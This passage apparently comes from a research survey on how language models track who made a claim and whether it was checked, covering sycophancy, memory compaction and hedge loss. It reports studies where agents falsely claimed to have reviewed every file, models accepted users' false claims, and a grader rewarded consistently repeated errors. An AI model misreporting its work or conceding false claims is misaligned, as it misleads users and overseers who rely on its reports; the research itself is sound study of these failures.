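| Model | Persuasion: stated view | Persuasion: action | Reading: stated view | Reading: action |
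|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 43.3% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2% | 37.8% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8% | 25.0% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4% | 19.4% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

Persuasion had larger effects than reading, but the two conditions used different questions, which may explain part of the gap. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated views after reading alone. When models did their own web research on the topics, their stated views moved less, by 1.7% for GPT-5 and about 10% for most of the others.

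GPT-5's stated views changed more often than its behavior, while the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 4 under persuasion. A model's stated views are therefore a poor guide to what it will do. In the grant example, a model might say when asked that it is unsure about equipment and still put the laptops in the budget.

Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' stated views changed within the first few rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation grew. This order is what one would expect if models first agreed and then gradually worked from what they had agreed to. But the persuader was still arguing in the later rounds, and actions may have taken longer to change than views. A change of view on a moral dilemma is also not necessarily sycophantic, since the arguments may have been good.

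### Standing by a failing decision

Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in. Testing for it is a natural way to check whether a model's past choices constrain its later ones. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a test from a classic study of people. The model acted as a finance executive and invested 10 million dollars in one of two divisions. It then learned how that division had performed over five years and divided another 20 million between the two.

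After bad results, o4-mini gave only 4.65 million on average to the division it had originally chosen, slightly less than the 5.18 million it gave when a predecessor had made the first investment. In 500 trials as an adviser, it never supported an executive's plan to put more money into a failing division.

Two other versions produced very different results. In one, two models discussed the investment. They escalated in 99.2% of trials when they were equals and in 46.2% when one was in charge and the other only advised. In the last version, the prompt described an executive who had championed the failing division for over 20 years, held stock options tied to it and was paying for a divorce and a child's tuition. The model gave that division 68.95% of the money on average.

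The peer discussions come closest to showing agreement become commitment, because each model could build on the other's approval, but Barkett and colleagues did not test whether that was the cause. In the executive's story, the commitment came from the prompt, not from an earlier decision by the model, and the stock options gave the character a selfish reason to favour the division. All four versions tested only one model, so the results may not hold for others.

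### When consistency earns points

Users dislike assistants that contradict themselves, and evaluators often reward consistency. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on 2,620 conversations in which a simulated user made three related requests that required tools. Another model graded each conversation on five qualities, including correctness (30% of the total score) and consistency (20%).

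The paper describes consistency as agreement between the model's claims and the tools' output, but the grader's instructions define it differently. The grader must not penalise a model for misreading a tool result "as long as it remains consistent afterward", and must mark any later statement that contradicts an earlier one, with no exception for corrections.

Suppose a model misreads a cap of 45,000 euros as 54,000. If it repeats 54,000 to the end, it could get 1.0 for consistency and 0.25 for correctness. If it notices the mistake halfway and corrects it, it might get 0.5 for consistency and 1.0 for correctness. Together, the two scores add this much to the total:

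- Error repeated: 0.20 × 1.0 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.275
- Error corrected: 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 1.0 = 0.40

The correction still gets the higher total score because the grader scores correctness separately and gives it more weight. Anyone who used the consistency score alone to compare or train models would reward the repeated error.

GPT-5.4 mini had the highest consistency score of the nine models, 0.924, but the second-lowest rate of completed requests, 56.3%. In one conversation it scored a perfect 1.0 for consistency while failing all three of the user's requests about a phone, mostly by giving up. The metric covers only facts that came from tools. If it also covered users' claims, it would give a perfect score in the laptop budget example, where the model said that equipment was eligible and kept to that answer.

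### Evidence for the two steps together

Controlled studies have documented the first step in many models. The evidence for the second is mostly indirect, and few studies track how a model uses a user's claim in later work after conceding it.

In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) show how quickly a model can restate a user's claim in its own words. They had five models write true and false statements about 1,000 films, then check the statements without seeing the labels. A user then named two of the model's own false scenes as favourites. DeepSeek Reasoner accepted 64.6% of these scenes, Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.7%, GPT-5 13.3% and Grok 4 11.2%. Claude Opus 4 rarely accepted them. Most of the scenes the models accepted were ones they had marked as false when checking.

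Gemini and DeepSeek often elaborated on a false claim when they agreed with it. For example, Gemini praised a nonexistent scene in the Indian comedy *3 Idiots* as "subtle but profoundly impactful" and explained what it revealed about the character. The conversation history then contains an argument for the false claim as well as the claim itself. The main experiment did not test whether the models later relied on such arguments. In a smaller experiment, the user asked about a scene with a reference to Hitler, then pressed the point once more. On average, 12 models confirmed such a scene for 40.9% of films after the first question and 53.3% after either question, while only about 12% of the films mention him. The second figure includes every confirmation counted in the first, so it doesn't show whether a model took its agreement back.

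Studies that follow a false claim into later turns don't isolate the effect of the model's concession. In Jiang and colleagues' conversations about photographs, each new question repeated the user's falsehood. Similarly, in one ToolTurns conversation, GPT-4o mini could not find the date of a basketball game, the simulated user supplied an invented date and opponent, and the remaining requests were about that game. *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, comes closer, with 12-turn conversations designed to let unsupported premises build up. But its pilot has only 27 conversations and scores each one as a whole, which makes it hard to separate the first agreement from what the model later does with it.

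In a direct test, the user would stop pressing the claim once the model agreed that equipment was eligible. The conversation would move to other matters, and the user would later ask for a budget without mentioning equipment. In a second version, the researchers would replace the model's agreement with a neutral "Noted." Both versions would contain the user's claim, so if laptops appeared in more budgets after "You're right, equipment is an eligible cost," the difference would come from the model's own words. A third version, with the funder's rules pasted in before the budget, would show whether the model could still drop the claim.

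## Whether models know who made a claim and whether it was checked

Suppose the user in the grant example asks, "Why do you think the funder pays for equipment?" The model should answer that the user said so and that nobody has checked it. If the user then pastes in a rule that excludes equipment, the model should take the laptops out of the budget.

This exchange draws on three abilities: knowing where a claim came from, knowing whether anyone has checked it, and dropping it when it loses its support. A model can have any one of them without the others:

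- It may remember that the user supplied the 14 March deadline, but tell them later that it has "confirmed" the date.
- It may admit that nobody has checked the 60,000-euro cap, but keep the 20,000-euro shares after the user tells it to disregard the cap.
- It may recalculate the shares as soon as the user withdraws the cap, but say that the old figure came from the funder's website.

A claim's origin is a clue to whether it was checked, so it is easy to confuse the two. Suppose that in a conversation, somebody has checked 90% of the claims that came from documents and 10% of the rest. A model that labels every claim from a document "checked" and every other claim "unchecked" will be right 90% of the time without tracking any checks. It will be wrong about the exceptions, such as a guess that the user later confirmed with the funder.

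*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) includes a test of whether models can identify where a claim came from. A model reads a numbered conversation and a list of claims, and picks the message that most directly establishes each claim. The instructions describe the task as "source attribution, not truth verification", and tell the model to choose a user's message if the user explicitly endorsed the whole claim. A user who replies, "Yes, the cap is 60,000 euros," could therefore be credited as the source of that claim, even if they believed it only because the model said so.

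### Telling the user's words from its own

Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for people's ability to tell whether they perceived or imagined something they remember. In word-pair tests, people do better than chance but often mistake a word they imagined for one they saw.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted this test for six open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In some trials, the model received a pair of words, such as "bread" and "butter", and had to repeat the second. In others, it received only the first word and had to make up the second. It then judged whether it had been given the second word or had made it up, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

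The second word appeared in the model's reply in both kinds of trial, so the assistant marker alone could not distinguish them. The model also had to consider whether the user's message contained the word.

When the judgement came straight after the word, all six models recognised their own words every time, while their accuracy on the user's words ranged from 47.9% to 100%. The perfect scores on their own words overstate their ability, because the models tended to claim words as their own. Some also misread the user's word. When all the steps were in one turn, Gemma 3 12B failed to repeat the user's word correctly in 63.2% of trials, and a model that has written a different word has some reason to claim that word as its own. Spreading the steps over several turns cut these misreadings to 10.4%, but Gemma's accuracy about the origin of the words it repeated correctly fell from 100% to 53.5%.

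In a second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before judging any of them, all within one conversation. In some conditions, they also received feedback after every response. The table shows the average accuracy of the six models, where guessing would score 50%:

| Condition | User's words | Model's own words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed, no feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
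| Delayed, with feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models attributed most of their own words to the user. Feedback evened out the two kinds of error but did not make the models more accurate overall.

Accuracy on one kind of word can mislead, because a model that always answers "external" gets every one of the user's words right. In 376 of 400 conversations without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B got all of its own words wrong. A standard measure of discrimination corrects for this:

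d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of its own words that the model correctly labels as its own, and F is the share of the user's words that it wrongly labels as its own. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If H and F are equal, d′ is zero.

Without feedback, most of the models scored close to zero. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. A score of 2.0 is equivalent to getting about 84% of each kind of word right. With feedback, Llama's score after 10 pairs rose to 2.3, while Gemma 3 12B's fell to −0.95. Gemma's negative score means it could partly tell the words apart but labelled them the wrong way round.

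In the delayed test, the models' confidence differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale between right and wrong judgements. So if one of these models expressed certainty that a user had supplied a figure, that certainty would be no reason to believe it.

These models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, and single words are simpler than facts in a working conversation. Ranjan and colleagues used the default context length of the software that ran the models. If that was too short for some conversations, the models may have lost the early word pairs rather than confused their origin.

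### Recognising its own writing

Larger models do respond differently to text that they wrote themselves. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this through entropy, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when it considers many tokens likely:

H = −Σ p log p, summed over every possible next token

Here H is the entropy and p is the probability the model gives to each token. Five models each read their own and the other four models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had its lowest entropy when it read its own answers. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The raw version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, showed no such difference.

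Models may not need any idea of authorship to recognize their own text. A model's own text consists mostly of words it would have predicted, and Asvin G. and Lindsey found that unsurprising words made the models they tested more certain of what came next.

The researchers also tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could report who had written part of its answer. They inserted the beginning of an answer, let the model finish it, and asked the model whether someone else had written the beginning. On five topics, the model gave probabilities of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone else had. It seemed to compare the inserted text with what it had planned to write about. When the researchers altered the model's internal record of the question to match the inserted topic, the probability fell to 0.16 on one topic and below 0.01 on the others.

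More recent models notice some inserted text, but far from all of it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted passages that contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences. When asked, the model identified 9% to 35% of them, depending on their position, and never disowned text it had written. In another test, 14 models estimated whether someone had replaced a message in a conversation. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.80, meaning it would rate a random replaced message as more suspicious than a random original one 80% of the time. When the models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement.

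Even if a model could recognize its own writing perfectly, that ability alone would not let it distinguish statements it had looked up, like the ten-page limit, from those it had guessed, like the 60,000-euro cap.

### Telling a document from memory

Suppose the funder's page is in the context and the model also saw it in training. If the model answers that the cap is 45,000 euros, the user can't tell from the answer whether the model read the figure or recalled it. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap in systems that supply documents to a model. An answer that agrees with the document looks well supported even if the model did not use it. The user may find out only when the funder changes the cap and the model keeps giving the old one.

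Yu and colleagues compared the internal states of nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with and without a Wikipedia passage, and used the change to predict whether the passage had been part of each model's training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored from 0.71 to 0.95. The best predictions based only on the probability the model assigned to the text scored between 0.55 and 0.60.

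The researchers stress that a passage's presence in training does not show that the model relied on memory for a particular answer. The method also may not detect training at all. The passages treated as unseen dated from after February 2018, and models released in 2024 may well have trained on them too, so the method could be detecting the age of the text instead.

A simpler approach is to ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters produce such reports. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a simple question, such as what the capital of France is, and then said whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. The expected report was the document if it stated that the capital was Paris, and the model's own knowledge if the document was about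 something unrelated, such as snow on the hills.

A model stores the numbers it computes for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. After the model had answered, the researchers deleted the numbers for the document or replaced them with those for another document. The model's report never changed, although the model could quote the new document. The researchers then replaced the numbers for the question and answer with those from a run that had the same question and answer but a different document, and the report always changed to match that run.

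The models therefore relied on a trace from when they had answered, rather than rereading the document to see whether it supported the answer. A model would need such a trace to remember where a claim came from. It is unclear whether the trace records that the model used the document, or only that a supporting document was there.

The study does not establish how accurate such reports are in general, because the researchers kept only runs in which the model had given the expected report. The trace may also be lost in real applications. If software clears an old document and resends the rest of the conversation, the model normally recomputes the numbers for the later text without that document.

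### Reports of unfinished work

Agents often have a full record of what they checked, because their context lists every file they opened. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents' reports match that record. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as checking a set of mathematical proofs or auditing the security of a billing service. Each model did every task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of them. The prompts asked the agents to report how they scoped their review.

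The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, even though the files for each task fit within every model's context window. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agents' reports with the lists of opened files. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything. In another 27.5%, it did not mention the gap. Only 19.6% of the reports on incomplete reviews admitted that they were incomplete. The table shows seven of the models:

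| Model | Incomplete reviews | Of these: admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
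| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |

The false reports hid real problems. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are other agents that take on part of the work. Requiring them led to more complete reviews. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

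These results cover only what agents reported without follow-up questions. The researchers did not ask, for example, "Which files did you not open?", which an agent might have answered correctly from its context. The researchers suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, which would make false reports partly a problem of honesty rather than memory. They also chose demanding tasks because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false reports, so the percentages are not estimates of rates in ordinary work.

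In a long project, the agent's "I reviewed all the files" stays in the context, where it looks like a record of a check.

A small case study found less serious errors in such a record. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) examined ten announcements of software fixes on a platform where several agents work together. Four of the fixes could not be confirmed at the stated place. The relevant code was in a different file in two cases and a different directory in one, and the fourth failure was not reproducible. Lei and Lei were auditing their own system, and a human author operated the account that made the announcements, so these errors may be weak evidence about models.

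### Guesses about the user

Models also present guesses about the user as if the user had told them. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, then set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's home. A thirteenth model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about these people into four groups. Grounded claims restated the facts, and reasonable claims went one common-sense step further. Stereotyped claims relied on assumptions about groups, and fabricated claims had no basis. The over-inference rate is the share in the last two groups:

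over-inference rate = (stereotyped claims + fabricated claims) / all claims

The rate ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. The task mattered more than the model, with an average of 27.0% for gifts and 57.8% for homes. Describing a home without knowing anything about it requires making things up, so the high rates partly reflect the task itself. A guess about the user's furniture becomes a problem when the model later treats it as something the user said.

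After each task, the model reviewed its own response and sorted the claims. Qwen3-8B, which had the highest over-inference rate, reported the lowest, at 13.0%. Kimi K2.5 reported 58.2%, but its rate was 43.1%. Across the 12 models, the correlation between reported and actual over-inference rankings was −0.60, so models that reported less over-inference tended to do more of it. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. In either case, a user could not pick the most careful model from these self-reports. Sun and colleagues think that some models apply stricter labels than others.

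Self-reports were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. The researchers tested how well each model's reported rates identified the responses with more over-inference than its median response. Scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, and nine of the 12 models scored above 0.75. These scores apply to whole responses, so they do not show that a model can identify which claims within a response are unsupported.

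The models did much better when Sun and colleagues asked them to list what they could infer about a person and give the evidence. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these inferences incorrect. The comparison is not quite fair, because a model can stick to safe inferences when it writes a list. But it suggests that models can often separate evidence from guesswork when asked, but don't do it while they write.

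In a pilot, the models kept profiles of two invented people over eight rounds of conversation. Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the person had contradicted it. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in one profile after the person described visiting a big city for the first time. The models had instructions to keep existing entries, which probably contributed.

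### When a claim loses its support

A claim can still be justified after one of the reasons for it is lost. If the user says the lookup behind the ten-page limit was for a different funding programme, the model should stop relying on that limit, unless the funder's page for this year's call also gives a limit of ten pages. Programs called truth maintenance systems handle such cases by storing the reasons for each conclusion, which a chat transcript does not do.

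Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether models can make this distinction. In their simplest task, the model must choose a candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B, then the user withdraws B's priority and asks again. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In the other version, a different candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

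In general terms, if E₀ is the original evidence and R is the part that the user withdraws, the model should answer from what remains:

E₁ = E₀ ∖ R

A model that always repeats its answer fails when the answer should change, and one that always changes it fails when the answer should stand. Park and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on this task and three others. The table shows their average accuracy, first when they answered directly and then when they gave a brief reason before answering:

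| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stand | Answer should change | Should stand, with a reason | Should change, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| Tracking where a person is | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

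On the candidate task, the models usually changed their answer when they should, but they also gave up an answer that was still right more than half the time. The high score for changes on FOLIO may not reflect good judgement, because the right answer in those cases was always "Unknown", and a model could get it by answering "Unknown" whenever the user withdrew anything.

The averages hide large differences between models. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned five of the ten. Before fine-tuning, these five kept the right candidate in anywhere from 17.1% of cases (Qwen3-14B) to 91.1% (Llama 3.1 8B). Qwen3-14B always changed its answer correctly when it should, so it seems to have treated nearly every withdrawal as a reason to change. Llama was also accurate when the answer should change, at 96.8%. Larger models weren't always better at keeping right answers, as the smaller Qwen3-4B kept more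 of them than Qwen3-14B.

Some models' written reasons suggest that they misunderstood the user. After the user withdrew a candidate's priority, these models excluded that candidate altogether and compared only the other two. Models may also take a repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. That would fit the results of Kumaran and colleagues, who found that models overreacted when an adviser disagreed.

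Telling five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence raised their accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points when the answer should stand. Fine-tuning on examples of the same task raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. But models trained on the candidate task improved by only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other tasks, so they may have learned the pattern of the task rather than how to reconsider evidence.

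For the grant application, then, a model's readiness to drop the 60,000-euro cap is not enough, because the same model might also abandon the ten-page limit after losing one of two good reasons for it.

### Status over a long dialogue

The evidence for the three abilities comes from different models and mostly from short conversations. Larger models respond differently to their own writing, and Llama 3.3 70B could usually tell its own words from the user's after a delay. Most other models in that test could not without feedback. The best evidence on checking comes from recent agents, including Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, whose reports were often wrong even though the record was in their context. The results on withdrawal come from small and medium-sized open-weight models in two-turn conversations, where some models revised selectively and others changed almost every answer.

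None of these studies tests whether a model can report, dozens of messages after a claim, if anyone has checked it. The word-pair test comes closest, with conversations of up to 40 exchanges, but it covers only the origin of single words. The agents in the file reviews worked through long tasks, but each reported only on its own actions and only at the end. In a real project of that length, the messages that show whether a claim was checked may no longer be in the context, because software has replaced them with a summary that leaves out who said what and whether anyone was sure.

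## How summaries and stored memory drop doubts and sources

Software can use compaction to continue a long session, and memory extraction to pick out individual facts and store them for later sessions. A language model usually does the rewriting in both cases.

### How compaction works

According to Tirmazi and colleagues, Codex starts compaction when the conversation passes a set size, somewhat below the context window. It sends the whole history to the model with a fixed instruction to summarise it, and the summary then replaces the history. Claude Code first tries steps that need less computation, such as shortening large tool outputs.

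When the context fills up again, the model summarises a text that contains its earlier summary. Summarising the full transcript every time would avoid this, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history costs about 13 dollars with Claude Fable 5 and takes about 26 minutes to write. Codex shows users a warning that "multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

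The model has to choose what to keep before anyone asks the next question, but a doubt about a claim matters only if someone later relies on that claim. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of compaction methods, reports that systems almost always let a language model judge what is important.

As Kwon (2026) points out in *FACTWASH*, developers also tune these systems for brevity, speed and correct answers. If the test question is "What is the cap?", "reportedly 60,000" and "60,000" earn the same mark, and the second is shorter. A check for factual errors doesn't catch the missing "reportedly" either, because the original text also gave 60,000. Kwon calls this failure "factwashing". The claim remains, but the reader can no longer tell who made it, how sure they were, or when it was true.

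### Two rounds of summary

Suppose the model in the grant example was careful when it first mentioned the cap. Two compactions could change its statement like this:

| Stage | Text in the context |
|---|---|
| Original reply | From memory, the cap is probably 60,000 euros, not checked. |
| First summary | Cap about 60,000 euros (unconfirmed). Ten-page limit. Three partners, equal shares. |
| Second summary | Cap 60,000 euros, 20,000 per partner. Ten pages. |

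The first summary drops the source, so a reader can't tell whether the figure came from the model's memory, the user or a document. It keeps the doubt only as a word in brackets. The second summary drops that word too, so the cap looks as certain as the page limit.

Once a summary drops a doubt, later summaries can't restore it, because the model writes each one from the summary before it. If each round has an 80% chance of keeping a doubt, the doubt has a 64% chance of surviving two rounds and a 33% chance of surviving five. The risk comes from careless compression rather than short histories, since one-sentence summaries of earlier replies can improve later replies.

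### Memory that stores facts

A memory program such as mem0 works on smaller pieces of text. A model reads a new message and writes each fact in it as a separate sentence. The program compares each sentence with what it has already stored, then adds it, uses it to update an older entry, or ignores it. In a later session, the program finds entries that resemble the new request and puts them in the context.

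Some extractors remove doubts on purpose. Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026), in *CIG*, built one on mem0's design to measure how much each remark adds to a public debate. They instruct the model to leave out phrases such as "I think" or "maybe", because a program can more reliably judge whether one claim implies another when both are plain statements. "I feel that maybe the transport cost is too high" becomes "The transport cost is too high". They also store the speaker's name, so a reader can still see whose opinion it was.

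That trade-off is sensible for analysing debates, but it would cause problems in a working project. Suppose a user says, "Maybe the cap is 60,000," and a week later, "The cap is 60,000." Both become the same stored sentence. Under Chen and colleagues' rules, the program keeps the older entry and ignores the newer one as a duplicate, so the memory would not show that the user had become sure.

Other extractors remove doubts without any such instruction. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested mem0 with four models as the extractor: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Each model processed five casual remarks that an employee called Alice had become an administrator. Every model stored the claim with no sign of uncertainty in at least four of the five cases.

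This result is weaker than it looks because none of the five casual remarks the paper lists contains a hedge such as "probably" or "reportedly". One reads, "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." A plain record of that sentence loses only the casual tone and perhaps the speaker.

Tests with real hedges gave more mixed results. Kwon gave statements about 12 invented people to Zep, a memory service that keeps a network of dated facts. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a plain fact, but it did so with "rumor has it" for 11 of the 12 people, and it removed the source from all 12 claims that had one. In *FACTWASH*, an automatic checker flagged five of the eight entries that mem0 wrote from hedged hearsay, although about one in four of its flags on real entries is a false alarm.

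### Which hedges an agent heeds

Keeping a hedge helps only if the model that reads it later takes it into account. To test this, Kwon had five models decide whether to grant Alice's requests for access, deny them, or pass them to a person. Alice was really only allowed to view files, but the agent's memory contained some version of the claim that she was an administrator. The table shows the share of requests that each model wrongly granted:

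| Wording in memory | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably", "may be", "might be" | 0% | 0% | 13% | 13% | 9% |
| "Unverified", "not confirmed", "never checked" | 0% | 1% | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| "Rumor has it", "someone said", "reportedly" | 37% | 27% | 54% | 40% | 36% |
| "Reportedly" alone | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |

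On this mix of requests, an agent that fully believes the claim would have a wrong-grant rate of 81%, so four of the models treated "reportedly" the same as no hedge. Naming a source also had little effect. When the memory attributed the unhedged claim to "a user", only Haiku became clearly more cautious, with 47% wrong grants. Attributing the claim to an invented "system of record" made no model clearly more cautious.

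The models ignored "reportedly" in different ways. In a follow-up, Sonnet wrongly granted 19 requests, and in 18 of them it mentioned that the claim was unverified. GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned this. GPT-5.4, a more capable model, wrongly granted only 5% of requests across the three hearsay wordings, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

The most useful hedge also depended on the task. In a second test, the agent used a memory that overstated the remaining budget to decide which expenses to approve. A model that fully believed the figure would wrongly approve 38% of the expenses. Adding "probably" reduced this to 5% for Haiku but left the other four models between 30% and 38%. A note saying that nobody had reconciled the figure with the accounts reduced it to 5% or less for all five. In the grant example, "not checked" might therefore protect the budget better than "probably",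 and a summary that kept only "probably" could lose the more useful hedge.

These results come from small, invented scenarios. Each figure in the access test is based on 12 series of six requests about the same employee, with the models' randomness turned off. Kwon presents the rates as exact descriptions of those cases, not as estimates of how often agents go wrong in real use.

As one simple remedy, Kwon changed the extraction prompt to make the model keep any hedge or attribution in the stored sentence. On hedged hearsay, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and the share of requests the agent passed to a person rose from 35% to 70%. The new prompt did not make the model add doubts to statements the user had made confidently.

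### Doubt in a labelled field

How often hearsay loses its doubts in practice is uncertain. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 55% of memory entries written from conversational hearsay lost the claim's standing (who made it and how sure they were), compared with 7% of those from business email. But *FACTWASH*, the source of these figures, gives them as shares of bad entries, not of all entries. Its counts support that reading. Of 29 bad entries in one set of labelled examples, 27 contained something the source text had never stated, which leaves two, or 7%. On this reading, the figures show what usually goes wrong in bad entries from each kind of text, but not how often entries go wrong.

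Word lists are a poor way to find lost hedges, because people express doubt in too many ways to list. Kwon's word lists found 94% of the negations in texts that other researchers had annotated, but only 66% of the hedges and 49% of the attributions. Adding forty phrases raised the share found from 25% to 92% on the examples the phrases were drawn from, but the longer list found only 14% on new examples.

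Kwon therefore tried changing how the memory is written. The hypothesis was that a model shortening a text removes what looks like phrasing and keeps what looks like content. "Reportedly" looks like phrasing, while a labelled field looks like content. For the grant, such an entry would be:

- Claim: the cap is 60,000 euros
- Source: the model's memory
- Certainty: unverified
- As of: unknown

This is a small version of the claim record, which also lists evidence and dependencies.

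The experiment used 60 claims about various subjects. Kwon wrote each one twice, with its source and certainty either in labelled fields or in brackets after the sentence. A model then compressed the note along with seven unrelated ones, to a total of either 25 or 12 words. Another copy of the model, which could not see the original, judged whether the result presented the claim as fact, presented it as uncertain, or left it out. After the first results, Kwon wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction, and repeated the test on one model. The table shows how often the doubt survived:

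| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% | 28.6% |
| Brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% | 13.1% |
| Claims for which fields did better | 37 | 30 | 38 |
| Claims for which brackets did better | 2 | 8 | 1 |

Labelled fields have a consistent advantage of about 15 points, but even with them Haiku lost the doubt in about 70% of cases. Often it left out the whole claim, which is less dangerous than storing it as a fact. With a 25-word limit, Haiku stored 28% of the bracketed claims as plain facts, compared with 11% of the labelled ones. These limits are extremely tight, and Kwon claims no benefit at looser ones, where the effect was small.

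The experiments only partly support the explanation. Labels helped both models, by 9.7 and 12.8 points, while padding the bracketed version with extra words helped neither. But writing the doubt as full sentences helped Haiku by 12.5 points and barely helped Sonnet. Labels showed no benefit when scored by a program that uses no language model, though that program could not detect doubts written as labels.

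Labelled fields worked worst when sources disagreed. In one example, the sales team named the Helsinki office as responsible for a client, but the account plan listed Berlin, and a single source field had to hold both. The grant application has the same problem once the funder's page contradicts the model's memory of the cap.

The test also measures only whether a reader could recover the doubt, not whether an agent would act on it. *Manufactured Confidence* gives reason to worry that an agent might not. When Kwon attached an "unverified" tag to mem0's confident record about Alice, wrong grants fell from 72%, but only to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. Kwon concludes that doubt works better in the sentence itself than in a separate label. The form of doubt that best survives compression may therefore not be the one agents heed most, and nobody has yet tested survival and effect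 on agents together.

### What coding agents learn about their own summaries

After compaction, the software can warn the model that its context is incomplete. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) compares what several coding tools include. Pi is a coding agent, and pi-vcc and TC are add-ons that shorten its history with fixed rules instead of a model-written summary. Woolford and Suzuki's group designed TC.

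| Software | What it discloses about missing content | How it describes the remaining statements | Access to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | Only that a summary has replaced the history | No description | None |
| pi-vcc | No list of what it removed | No description | A search tool |
| Claude Code | That a summary has replaced older messages | The summary may be out of date | The location of the full transcript |
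| TC | The kinds of content it removed | They are earlier claims, to keep apart from evidence | A search tool that also covers the agent's reasoning |

Only TC labels the content it carries over as earlier claims. Claude Code's message is fairly open about the summary's limits, but it also instructs the agent to continue "as if the break never happened".

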